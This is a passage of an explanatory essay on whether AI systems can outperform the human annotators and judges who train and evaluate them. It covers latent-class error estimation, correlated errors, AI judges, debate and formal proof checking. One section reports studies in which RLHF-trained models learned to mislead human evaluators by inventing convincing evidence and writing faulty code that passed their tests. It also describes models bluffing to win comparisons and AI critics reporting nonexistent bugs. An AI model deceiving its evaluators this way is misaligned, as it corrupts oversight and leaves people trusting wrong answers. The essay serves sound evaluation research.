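Xu and colleagues tested both assumptions on pictures whose answers they knew. A program drew 20 to 40 coloured shapes in each picture. One task was to name the most common of three colours, and the other was to name the most common of five shapes. Ten paid annotators labelled 100 pictures for each task. They were right 83.6 percent of the time on colours and 54.2 percent on shapes.

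The first assumption held, though not by much. When one annotator was right, another was right 85.0 percent of the time on colours and 58.6 percent on shapes. The second assumption also held. Both systems were right every time the pooled colour label was wrong. When the pooled shape label was wrong, the stronger system was right 89.5 percent of the time and the weaker one 57.9 percent. These figures match 17 and 11 pictures out of 19, so the evidence for the weaker system is thin.

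But these systems were object detectors that had not learned from the annotators. They trained on 512 or 128 other computer-generated pictures, and people labelled only the test pictures. The training labels must have come from the program that drew the shapes, so there is no particular reason to expect the detectors to miscount the way a hurried person does. The experiment therefore supports the assumption for systems with their own source of correct answers, but does not test it for systems that learned from the people they are supposed to beat.

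Xu and colleagues recommend collecting some true labels to check the assumptions, which they say may fail if, for example, annotators collude. The assumptions can also fail without collusion if annotators learned the same error from a textbook.

### Estimating accuracy from the pattern of answers

An older family of methods is designed to estimate everyone's accuracy instead of bounding it. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed one in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* for patient records, where observers can make errors and nobody has the true value. In their latent-class model, each patient has a hidden class, such as ill or well, and each observer has their own error rates for each class. Within a class, the observers' mistakes are independent.

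For yes-or-no answers, let $\pi$ be the share of patients who are ill. Observer $i$ recognises an ill patient with probability $s_i$ and a well one with probability $c_i$. If $t_i$ is 1 when observer $i$ says "ill" and 0 otherwise, the probability of a particular set of answers is

$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n)=\pi\prod_i s_i^{t_i}(1-s_i)^{1-t_i}+(1-\pi)\prod_i c_i^{1-t_i}(1-c_i)^{t_i}.$$

The computer starts with a rough estimate of each patient's class, such as the majority answer, and calculates each observer's error rates as if that estimate were correct. It then uses those rates to revise the estimate, giving more weight to observers who appear accurate, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

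This can work without a single true answer because the labels supply as many numbers as the model has unknowns. Three observers can produce eight patterns of yes and no, and the frequencies of those patterns give seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns, namely $\pi$ and two error rates for each observer. Two observers supply only three numbers for five unknowns, but they are enough if they examine two groups of patients with different rates of illness and make errors at the same rates in both. That gives six numbers for six unknowns. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) uses this arrangement, which goes back to Hui and Walter in 1980, to check an AI classifier's stated probabilities, and it defines the groups by the classifier's own scores.

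The calculation is short enough to do by hand if each observer is equally accurate on both classes. Two observers with true accuracies $p_i$ and $p_j$ and independent mistakes agree at a rate $a_{ij}$ that satisfies

$$2a_{ij}-1=(2p_i-1)(2p_j-1),$$

and three such equations give

$$2p_1-1=\sqrt{\frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}}.$$

With the independent annotators, every $a_{ij}$ is 0.82, so the square root is 0.8 and each annotator's estimated accuracy is 90 percent. The system agrees with each of them on 87.6 percent of the questions, so its estimated accuracy is 97 percent. Both estimates are exactly right. The equations would fit equally well if everybody were wrong as often as they now seem to be right, so the analyst must also assume that people do better than chance.

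### Shared errors look like accuracy

In the example with shared mistakes, the same formula gives an accuracy of 92.8 percent for each annotator and slightly more than 100 percent for the system. The true accuracies are 86.7 percent for each annotator and 80 percent for the system. The system's impossible estimate suggests a problem, but sampling error could also push the estimate for a very accurate system above 100 percent.

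The annotators' answers alone cannot show whether a system that copies the majority is better than its teachers. Three annotators who made independent mistakes and were each right 92.8 percent of the time would also be unanimous on 80 percent of the questions and split two to one on the other 20 percent. If yes and no are equally often the correct answer, the two groups produce every pattern of answers at the same rate. Yet the majority is right 98.5 percent of the time in the independent group and 80 percent in the other, so a system that copies it would be more accurate than its teachers in the independent group and less accurate in the other.

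Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, prove a general version of this for AI agents that screen items for a human expert. If the agents all depend on the same representation of an item, no statistic of their answers can distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one, however many agents there are. The same argument would apply to people. Dawid and Skene's method can still recover error rates, but only relative to a hidden class, and the answers cannot be used to test whether that class is the truth. In the example, the hidden class is what most annotators believe.

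Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show how little labels alone can prove when raters' mistakes may depend on each other in any way. Their raters are language models that label items positive or negative, and they ask what share of the items is truly positive. The data are consistent with any share from 0 to 100 percent, since the models might respond in the same way to both kinds of item. Assuming that truly positive items are at least as likely as others to be labeled positive doesn't narrow the range, because both kinds could still be equally likely to get that label.

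In practice, analysts rarely allow for anything so extreme, but even ordinary correlations between errors can badly distort estimates of accuracy. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four medical tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. They fitted the usual model, which assumes that tests err independently, to about half a million artificial datasets. It typically overestimated the correlated tests' ability to detect illness by about 9 percentage points, and in some cases by nearly 40. It also underestimated how well the other two tests recognised healthy patients. In a master's thesis, Torrance (1994) had found the same pattern for observers. The method understates the error rates of those who err together and overstates the error rates of any independent observer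 in the group.

That bias is a problem for anyone trying to show that a system has surpassed its teachers. It makes a system that has absorbed their mistakes look better than it is, because the system errs along with them, and makes one that has learned to avoid those mistakes look worse, because its errors are independent of theirs.

The standard checks for correlation are not much help. In the simulations, they identified the correct pair of tests 10 to 12 percent of the time and wrongly flagged the two independent tests in 50 to 65 percent of cases. Checks of the model's overall fit detected no problem in roughly a quarter to a third of the datasets. This matters because researchers don't always know whether their tests are correlated in this way, or whether they are correlated in every class of patient or only in some, as *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using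 latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) points out.

### More raters and better models

Adding annotators removes independent mistakes quickly and shared ones hardly at all. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a formula for evaluators whose biases have correlation $\rho$. A panel of $k$ of them reduces bias as well as

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent evaluators would. Twelve people whose similar training gives them a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 1.1. Their random noise meanwhile falls to 0.29 of one person's, so the panel's verdicts become steadier without becoming much less biased.

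Modelling the dependence between tests helps when the analyst knows which tests are related. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, based simulations on real studies of HIV, tuberculosis and other infections. Assuming independence did no harm in the HIV case, where only two tests were related. It produced biased estimates in the more complex cases, and in those based on tuberculosis and visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease, the bias stayed about the same when the sample grew from 2,000 patients to 5,000. Specifying in the model which tests were related gave much less bias. Having the computer find the relationships worked fairly well when they existed only among ill patients. When they existed among both ill and healthy patients, 22 percent of the runs failed to converge on an answer, and about half failed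 at the largest sample size.

Medical researchers can often guess which tests are related from what they measure. For example, two antibody tests will probably fail on the same patients. It is harder to predict which misconceptions a group of annotators share, and researchers may not be able to work this out from the data either. According to *Latent Class Analysis*, a discussion of how to evaluate tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, rival models of how tests depend on one another are usually very hard to tell apart with ten or fewer tests, even though they give substantially different estimates of accuracy.

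*CARE* (2026) applies the idea to language models that grade other models' work. It looks for several hidden causes behind the grades, so that a shared bias, such as one toward long answers, can be separated from quality. Its combined grades were more accurate than those from majority voting or simple averaging. But as Chang and Zhang point out, identifying which hidden cause is quality and which is bias takes a further assumption or a rule of thumb.

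All these models also assume that each item has one true class, which is a problem when annotators legitimately disagree. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) describes how Dawid and Skene's method, applied to labels on whether content is safe, treats the minority's view as incompetence and puts nearly all the probability on "unsafe". The method is designed to recover a single answer, but a system that matched that answer would have beaten the minority only because the method had defined their view as wrong.

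### Contradictions and a few true answers

Logic can expose some shared mistakes without an answer key. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) gave language models pairs of claims of which exactly one was true, such as one claim that 61 is less than 72 and another that it is greater. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models accept both, they share a mistake, so their rate of shared error is at least the rate at which this happens. Applied to the models' written answers on five sets of claims, this test revealed between 30 and 78 percent of the shared mistakes, after the researchers corrected for a tendency to say yes.

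The rest were undetectable because the models had accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, and those two answers are consistent with each other. A system trained to be consistent will make nearly all its mistakes that way, so it could share many errors with its teachers while the guaranteed minimum stayed near zero. Choosing models from different developers didn't help much either. When the researchers read the models' judgments from their internal activity, this choice lowered the correlation between the models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. When they read the judgments another way, that share rose slightly.

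Even limited outside evidence helps more than extra labels of the same kind. Suppose a validation study shows that a rater is right at least 90 percent of the time on true positives and on true negatives, and the rater says yes to 40 percent of new items. By Chen and colleagues' bounds, the true share of positives must then lie between 33 and 44 percent, however the rater's mistakes are distributed. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines a small set of trusted labels with a much larger set from an unreliable AI judge. It uses the trusted labels to limit the judge's plausible error rates, then estimates those rates together with the quantity of interest. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 30 percent compared with the strongest alternative tested, with the largest gains where trusted labels were scarce.

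Their trusted labels come from people, however, so they can't be used to test whether a system has surpassed people. The true answers have to come from something that doesn't share the teachers' mistakes, such as a biopsy or a DNA test. A small sample can be enough. In the example with shared mistakes, true answers to 100 randomly chosen questions would show that the majority and the system were wrong on the same 20 or so. The sample has to include questions on which the system and the majority agree, because in that example they never disagree.

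## Can a less skilled judge recognise better work?

People can often recognise work that is better than their own when it leads to a result they can see. A patient who could not have chosen the right drug can still notice that the fever has gone. Without such a result, a judge has to go by how the work looks, and a system trained to please judges can learn to produce work that looks better but isn't. Anyone who asks people, or AI models, which of two answers is better therefore needs a reason to think that those judges can tell the difference.

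### What a novice can go on

Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, asked how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree. The novice has no opinion on the subject that he trusts enough to use, so he can't simply check who is right. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that he may still have:

- the arguments the experts give
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the experts by people who know the field, including credentials
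- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

An argument can convince a novice directly if he can see that its premises are true and support the conclusion, but in a specialist dispute he usually can't. He may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves objections unanswered, and Goldman counts that as some evidence of expertise. Quick, smooth replies are weaker evidence, because a well-coached witness can give them too.

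Agreement helps only if the experts who agree are at least partly independent. Write $X(H)$ for "expert X believes claim $H$". When two experts both believe $H$, the strength of the evidence is

$$\frac{P(X(H),Y(H)\mid H)}{P(X(H),Y(H)\mid \neg H)}=\frac{P(X(H)\mid H)}{P(X(H)\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(Y(H)\mid X(H),H)}{P(Y(H)\mid X(H),\neg H)}.$$

If Y would follow X just as readily whether $H$ was true or false, the last fraction is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. By this reasoning, a guru and a thousand devoted followers count as one opinion, and the same problem undermines estimates of accuracy based on agreement between annotators. Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that the principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. For instance, followers may have chosen their leader carefully, in which case their choice is evidence about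 the leader's reliability.

Goldman illustrates the effect of interests with a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38 percent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Training an AI system on people's approval creates a similar bias, because it reinforces whatever answers people approve of, whether or not they are accurate.

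Track records may be the novice's best evidence. Hardly anyone today can say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will know. An astronomer whose predictions keep coming true therefore demonstrates expertise to people who could not have made them. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of thousands. But novices often have no record to consult. A juror, for example, can't look up how often each expert witness has been right.

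### When checking is easier than doing

People who rely on human judges often argue that checking work is easier than doing it. Goldman's example of repairs supports this. Someone who doesn't know what is wrong with an air conditioner can still tell whether the room gets cold after the repair. The customer doesn't need to understand the repair, because the result is easy to observe and is exactly what they wanted.

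Checking a computer program can be much harder. One wrong output proves that a program is faulty, but to show that it is correct, a judge has to rule out errors on every possible input. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave ten students with Python experience up to ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a given problem. Although the students could run the program and write their own tests, they misjudged 31 percent of the programs from a model that had only learned to imitate correct solutions. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, whereas the benchmark used about 34.

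Another group of 35 people judged answers to questions about long passages. They had the passage, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. With three minutes for each question, they were wrong 41 to 43 percent of the time, not much better than guessing. People could do the task with enough time, since readers without a time limit had set the correct answers. But checking an answer took most of the work of answering the question, because the judges had to find the relevant part of the passage.

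### Answers trained to win approval

Wen and colleagues studied what happens to such judges when a model trains for approval. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to earn high scores from a stand-in for human raters. For the passages, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded the model only for passing the two easiest tests. Passing those tests predicted the students' verdicts almost as well as one student's verdicts predicted another's.

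Real people then judged answers to 250 questions from each task, without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after this training. The proportion of correct answers barely changed.

| Change after training | Passages, specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts (%) | 42.9 to 58.5 | 40.8 to 48.2 | 31.3 to 45.7 |
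| Wrong answers that raters approved (%) | 41.0 to 65.1 | 46.7 to 70.2 | 29.6 to 47.9 |

In the first case, the raters were wrong more than half the time. Neither group had become careless, since the people reading passages used the full three minutes both times and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs. The trained model made up more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and kept its arguments for wrong answers consistent. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often.

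In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since questioned whether this would happen in ordinary training. They inspected the code and found that it cut the passages very short before showing them to the model. By another AI model's assessment, 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given no passage at all, so it could reward answers only for sounding plausible. The trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

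Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, after giving both models the full passages. They also switched to a newer language model and let it reason in writing before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original study it had stayed around 50. When they used the newer model with the shortened passages, accuracy remained close to chance, so most of the improvement came from restoring the missing text. They didn't repeat the human part of the study or retrain on the programming task. The original code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they doubted that this accounted for most of the effect on that task.

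Wen and colleagues reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the re-examination. They say that many developers shorten texts in this way, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate supervisors who have no time to read it. They stand by their claim that the deception was unintended. Their setup is still a poor guide to how often normal training misleads people, because a model that can't find the right answer can learn little except how to persuade. But the raters did make mistakes, and their approval rose without any rise in accuracy. A developer can't conclude from a ten-point rise in approval alone that the answers have improved.

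*Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80 percent. On a benchmark called Marketplace, RLHF also increased all four kinds of misleading language the researchers measured, including weasel words and unverified claims.

*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) offers a theory of why comparisons can reward bluffing. In its mathematical model, a person compares two systems' answers to judge which system is better informed, and the system they choose earns a reward. A system that doesn't know the answer therefore has an incentive to make a safe guess that fits what the person expects. This incentive is stronger when correct answers are usually close to the expected one and when one system starts with a better reputation. The system with the better reputation can be expected to guess more cautiously, which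 may make its ignorance harder to spot.

### Readers and writers

The passages and programs had correct answers that raters could miss, whereas literary quality is at least partly defined by readers' judgment. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI models with 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The writers produced 150 passages of up to 450 words, three in the style of each of 50 acclaimed authors. Three AI models received the same instructions, including 20 sample excerpts and an outline of the passage. For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on everything the author had published except the original of the passage.

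The trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between human and AI passages without knowing which was which. Nobody judged their own work. When judging style, readers also saw the original author's passage and chose the closer match.

The paper gives its results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. An odds ratio of 8.16 in favour of AI sounds like a preference of eight to one. But here it compares the odds of choosing the AI passage with the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI passage with probability $p$, the ratio is

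$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2,$$

so 8.16 corresponds to choosing AI about 74 percent of the time, or nearly three to one. The same conversion gives the figures for prompted AI in this table, and the paper itself reports the percentages for fine-tuned AI.

| AI passage preferred (%) | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, closer in style | 29 | 74 |
| Trained writers, better written | 27 | 58 |
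| General readers, closer in style | 51 | 80 |
| General readers, better written | 57 | 70 |

The two groups came to opposite conclusions about the quality of the prompted passages, so whether that AI wrote better than trained writers depends on whose preference counts. A publisher who wants to predict sales should probably ask general readers, who Chakrabarty and colleagues note better represent people who buy books. Someone judging a literary prize would have reason to ask the writers.

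The trained writers also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. Their agreement on the quality of the prompted passages was 0.41, compared with 0.08 among general readers, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the low figure to diverse tastes. It could also mean that many general readers saw little difference and chose almost at random. Asking the same readers to judge the same pairs again a month later would help distinguish these explanations, since readers who chose by taste should repeat their choices more often than readers who chose at random.

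The trained writers may also have recognised the prompted AI. The more strongly a detection program flagged a passage as machine-written, the less likely they were to choose it, while general readers showed no such tendency. Clichés explained about 16 percent of this effect. Disliking clichés is a judgment of quality, but even in a blind test, a reader who recognises a chatbot's habits may also mark the text down because a chatbot wrote it. After fine-tuning, the program flagged 3 percent of the AI's passages, down from 97 percent, and the trained writers slightly preferred the AI for quality.

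Even the fine-tuned models were not compared with the 30 authors they had learned from, whose own passages served only as the standard for style. The models outperformed other writers who were imitating those authors, but the models had trained on the authors' complete works, while the writers' instructions contained 20 excerpts. The result also rests on only 30 fine-tuned AI passages, one for each author, however many people read them.

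### Moral and business advice

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah.

The study measured how good the advice seemed. Nobody had an independent list of correct moral answers to compare it with. Good moral advice is sometimes unwelcome, which could lower its ratings, and the public's ratings can't show which adviser was better at giving such advice. A panel of ethicists might have disagreed with the public, but the panel's preference would also need to be defended as a standard, since ethicists disagree about what makes advice right.

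In business, clients and colleagues expect certain things from a good answer, which gives experienced judges more to check. Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, recruited 47 professionals to write 413 questions based on real decisions in European companies. In one, the head of a German grocery chain must choose among three expansion plans. Each question had a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer should do. Two of the professionals graded each answer without knowing who had written it. They scored its general quality from 1 to 5, marked it against the checklist, and ranked the competing answers. An answer counted as solving the question if it averaged at least 3 for quality and met at least 60 percent of the checklist.

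For 33 questions, the experts who wrote the question also wrote their own ideal answer. On these questions, the experts and Claude Fable 5, the best of six AI models, compare as follows.

| Measure | Experts | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions solved (%) | 92.4 | 39.4 |
| Ranked first (%) | 74.2 | 9.1 |
| Checklist met (%) | 94.9 | 54.8 |
| General quality (1 to 5) | 4.33 | 4.04 |

Much of this advantage may come from the way Arnal and colleagues built the test. The experts who wrote the answers also wrote the checklists, so they knew what the graders would look for. They had revised their questions, about 30 times on average, until an AI model's answers met no more than 60 percent of the checklist. The difference in general quality, which doesn't depend directly on the checklist, was only 0.29 points. The graders ranked the experts' answers first far more often, but they had the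 checklists in front of them. A fairer comparison would use answers from other professionals who had never seen the checklists.

These three studies used different judges, so their results shouldn't be combined into a single verdict on AI and human experts. A preference shows that a particular group of people, given a particular amount of time and information, liked one answer more. That can be enough when the goal is to please those people, as it may be for a novelist. If the goal is a decision that turns out well for the company, the preference is a forecast, and someone still has to compare it with what happens. Physicians' ratings of an AI's answers to patients also need to be compared with what happens.

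Experts also disagree about which answers are better. In EuroExec, the correlation between two graders' rankings of the same answers was only 0.34, on a scale from −1 to 1. An AI model's rankings had a higher correlation with those of individual graders, 0.47. Arnal and colleagues think this is because the AI exaggerated the differences between strong and weak models, and they warn against trusting it more than people. Another possible reason is that the AI was more consistent. Rankings with less random variation can match one person's rankings better than a second person's do. Consistency also helped Goldberg's equations outperform the psychologists they imitated. Either way, the higher correlation doesn't show that the AI was a better judge of business decisions.

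### AI models as judges

AI judges are cheap enough to grade thousands of answers, but developers often use them on newer models that may be better than the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this can turn a ranking upside down. Suppose a judge is right on 80 percent of yes-or-no questions. Three newer models get all of those right and also some of the questions the judge gets wrong, so their true accuracies are 85, 90 and 95 percent. If the judge's answers serve as the answer key, a newer model loses marks for being right where the judge is wrong, just as it would with human labels. With judge accuracy $a_J$ and model accuracy $a_M$, its score is

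$$a_J+(1-a_M).$$

The three models therefore score 95, 90 and 85 percent, exactly the wrong order.

Real models are seldom better than a judge on every question. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to grade the ten leading models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which Llama 3 70B itself scored 79 percent. The resulting ranking was badly out of order but not completely reversed.

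A highly accurate judge can still make such errors. If a fraction $r$ of its verdicts are correct, its estimate of a model's score can be too high or too low by as much as $1-r$. In the worst case, it overrates one model by that much and underrates another by the same amount, so its ranking of two models is guaranteed to be correct only if their true scores differ by more than $2(1-r)$. For a judge that is right 85 percent of the time, that is 30 percentage points, while leading models often differ by only a few.

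### What a few true labels can correct

Developers can correct the judge's bias by collecting true labels for a small sample. Suppose a judge estimates that a model is right on 82 percent of 100,000 questions. On a separate sample of 1,000 with true answers, the model is right 90 percent of the time while the judge's estimate is again 82. The correction adds the missing 8 points. If $s_j$ is 1 when the model's answer to question $j$ is truly correct, and $\tilde s_j$ is 1 when the judge says it is, the corrected estimate is

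$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-\tilde s_j),$$

where the first sum covers the large sample and the second covers the small one. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. But it still varies with the luck of the small sample, so the question is how much the judge's extra grades reduce that variation.

Dorner and colleagues prove that for any unbiased method, the gain depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the true scores and the judge's scores. Even with unlimited grades from the judge, $n$ true labels are worth at most

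$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

true labels without a judge. They also prove that $\rho^2$ is at most one half when the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers. The judge can then at best double the value of the true labels, which saves half of them.

Take a judge and a model that are each right on 90 percent of yes-or-no questions and make mistakes independently. Like two independent annotators of that accuracy, they agree 82 percent of the time. The covariance between the true scores and the judge's scores is $0.81-0.9\times0.82=0.072$, so

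$$\rho^2=\frac{0.072^2}{(0.9\times0.1)(0.82\times0.18)}\approx0.39,\qquad \frac{1000}{1-0.39}\approx1640.$$

One thousand true labels are therefore worth at most about 1,640, which reduces the 95 percent margin of error for the model's accuracy from about 1.9 percentage points to 1.5.

The gain is so small because the judge's objections carry little information. The judge and the model disagree on 18 percent of the questions, and the model is wrong in only half of those cases. Even if a judge with a 10 percent error rate caught every one of the model's mistakes, it would raise as many false alarms, and 1,000 labels would then be worth 1,800. A judge's value falls further as the model improves, but rises quickly if judging is easier than answering.

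| Model's accuracy | Judge's accuracy | Most that 1,000 true labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1,640 |
| 97% | 90% | 1,210 |
| 90% | 99% | 9,730 |

In experiments on MMLU with yes-or-no grades, the judges' grades more than doubled the value of the true labels only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge express uncertainty helped a little. Dorner and colleagues note that their results apply to any unreliable grader, including crowdworkers. If the majority of a crowd is less accurate than the system under test, many crowd labels are a poor substitute for a few true ones.

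The limit does not cover methods that accept some bias. Shen and colleagues use trusted labels to set a range for an AI judge's error rates. Their estimate has less random variation, but it is no longer guaranteed to be right on average. A small sample of labels gives only a wide range, and if the true error rates fall outside it, the final estimate will be biased. This trade-off can be worthwhile for estimating how often a model fails, but it is less suitable for proving that a model is slightly better than people.

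### Helping the judge

Researchers have also tried giving judges help from other AI models, which can split a task into smaller parts, write tests, criticise an answer or argue against it. They can test whether this help works with a design called sandwiching. They choose a task that experts can do, give it to less skilled judges with AI help, and compare the judges' verdicts with the experts' answers.

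Debate has made judges more accurate in some of these tests. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used questions from the same collection of long passages as Wen and colleagues, but their judges couldn't read the passages. Two AI models that could read them argued for opposite answers, using quotations as support. Human judges chose correctly 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help. The accuracy of weaker AI models acting as judges rose from 48 to 76 percent. A year earlier, Julian Michael and colleagues had found a similar advantage with human debaters. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate, and 74 percent of the time after hearing from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases.

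Quotations may explain much of this success. In Goldman's terms, they let the novice assess a claim that otherwise only the expert could assess. The judges in these studies lacked information but could understand it once they saw it. Quoting a line of a proof won't help someone who can't follow the proof. In another 2024 study, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that debate beat unaided answering when the judge lacked access to a text, but the results were mixed when the judge was just a weaker model with the same information.

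A critic that points to a bug gives the judge something specific to test, which is much easier than searching the whole program. But when Nat McAleese and colleagues trained AI critics at OpenAI in 2024, the critics sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and made fewer false reports. Working together this way depends on the person being able to tell a real bug from an invented one.

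Wen and colleagues also point out that most studies of assisted judging haven't tested it on subtle, misleading errors. Those are the errors that remain after training has removed the ones people notice. A better test would be to train a model to persuade assisted judges, then measure whether those judges still reach correct verdicts.

Sandwiching also needs experts who know the right answers, so it can't directly test judges on work that no expert can assess. A method that lets students judge as well as professors do may or may not let professors judge a system that is better than they are. It is most likely to do so when the system's work can be divided into steps that a professor can check individually, and when a mistake in any step would be noticeable.

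## What can be checked without relying on the teachers' judgment?

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, and anyone can compare a forecast with what happened. Neither check depends on whether an expert finds the work convincing, so a system can pass either one by doing something its teachers could not. Where no such check exists, contradictions between a system's answers can still prove that it has made a mistake. If people have written an answer key, carefully rechecking the questions where the system disagrees with it can show which is more accurate.

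### A proof that nobody can yet explain

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from its expected value. As Maier reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge published about 17 million lines of code instead of a paper, and he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. A prose version he drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages.

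*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct the day after its release, though no panel of experts could have read the code in a day. This was possible because Alpöge had written it in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that checking a formal proof means checking every step, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this. If the kernel works properly and accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, regardless of who found the proof or whether anyone understands it.

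The kernel could have a bug. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner, who wrote one of the proof checkers, recalls a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers that year, as AI models became good at finding them. The usual protection is to run several checkers written by different programmers, since these are unlikely to share a bug. Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof also come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) compiling all 175,187 files and running two checkers without errors. Five days after the release, a team at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, and six checkers accepted that as well.

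None of these programs can check whether the formal statement matches what people meant. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean allows $a$, $b$ and $c$ to be zero, which makes the statement false and therefore impossible to prove, since $0^3+0^3=0^3$. A mistake that made the statement easier to prove would be more dangerous. If the statement covered only $n=4$, a case that Fermat proved himself, Lean would accept a short proof that people could mistake for a proof of the full theorem.

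For the Riemann hypothesis, people had to confirm that the formal statement amounts to this:

$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\quad s\ne1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12.$$

Here $\zeta$ is Riemann's zeta function, whose zeros determine how the primes are distributed. The exclusions remove the zeros mathematicians already understood and the one point where the function has no ordinary value. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, where specialists had vetted it. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

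Other results need more care. OpenAI released several hundred AI-generated mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code. According to the Xena blog, the code for about 38 of those doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. The statement of another AI-produced result, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked some of the most intricate definitions.

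The Riemann proof shows that Alpöge and Claude together did what no mathematician had managed in 167 years. The main evidence for how much Claude contributed is Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting, and he guided the work to the right analogous problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He credits Claude with using an extremely long chain of constructions called theta lifts, a step he expected to astonish other mathematicians. Testing whether Claude could have done it without him, or with a less able partner, would take a different experiment. One success also gives no success rate, so it can't show how Claude compares with number theorists on a typical problem.

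### Forecasts and what happened next

Hardly anyone expected the proof so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports a prediction by superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and they had put the chance that another of those would fall by the end of 2026 at 10 percent. That doesn't make them bad forecasters, because events with a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten. It takes many questions to judge a forecaster, and a rule for scoring the answers. The usual one is the Brier score,

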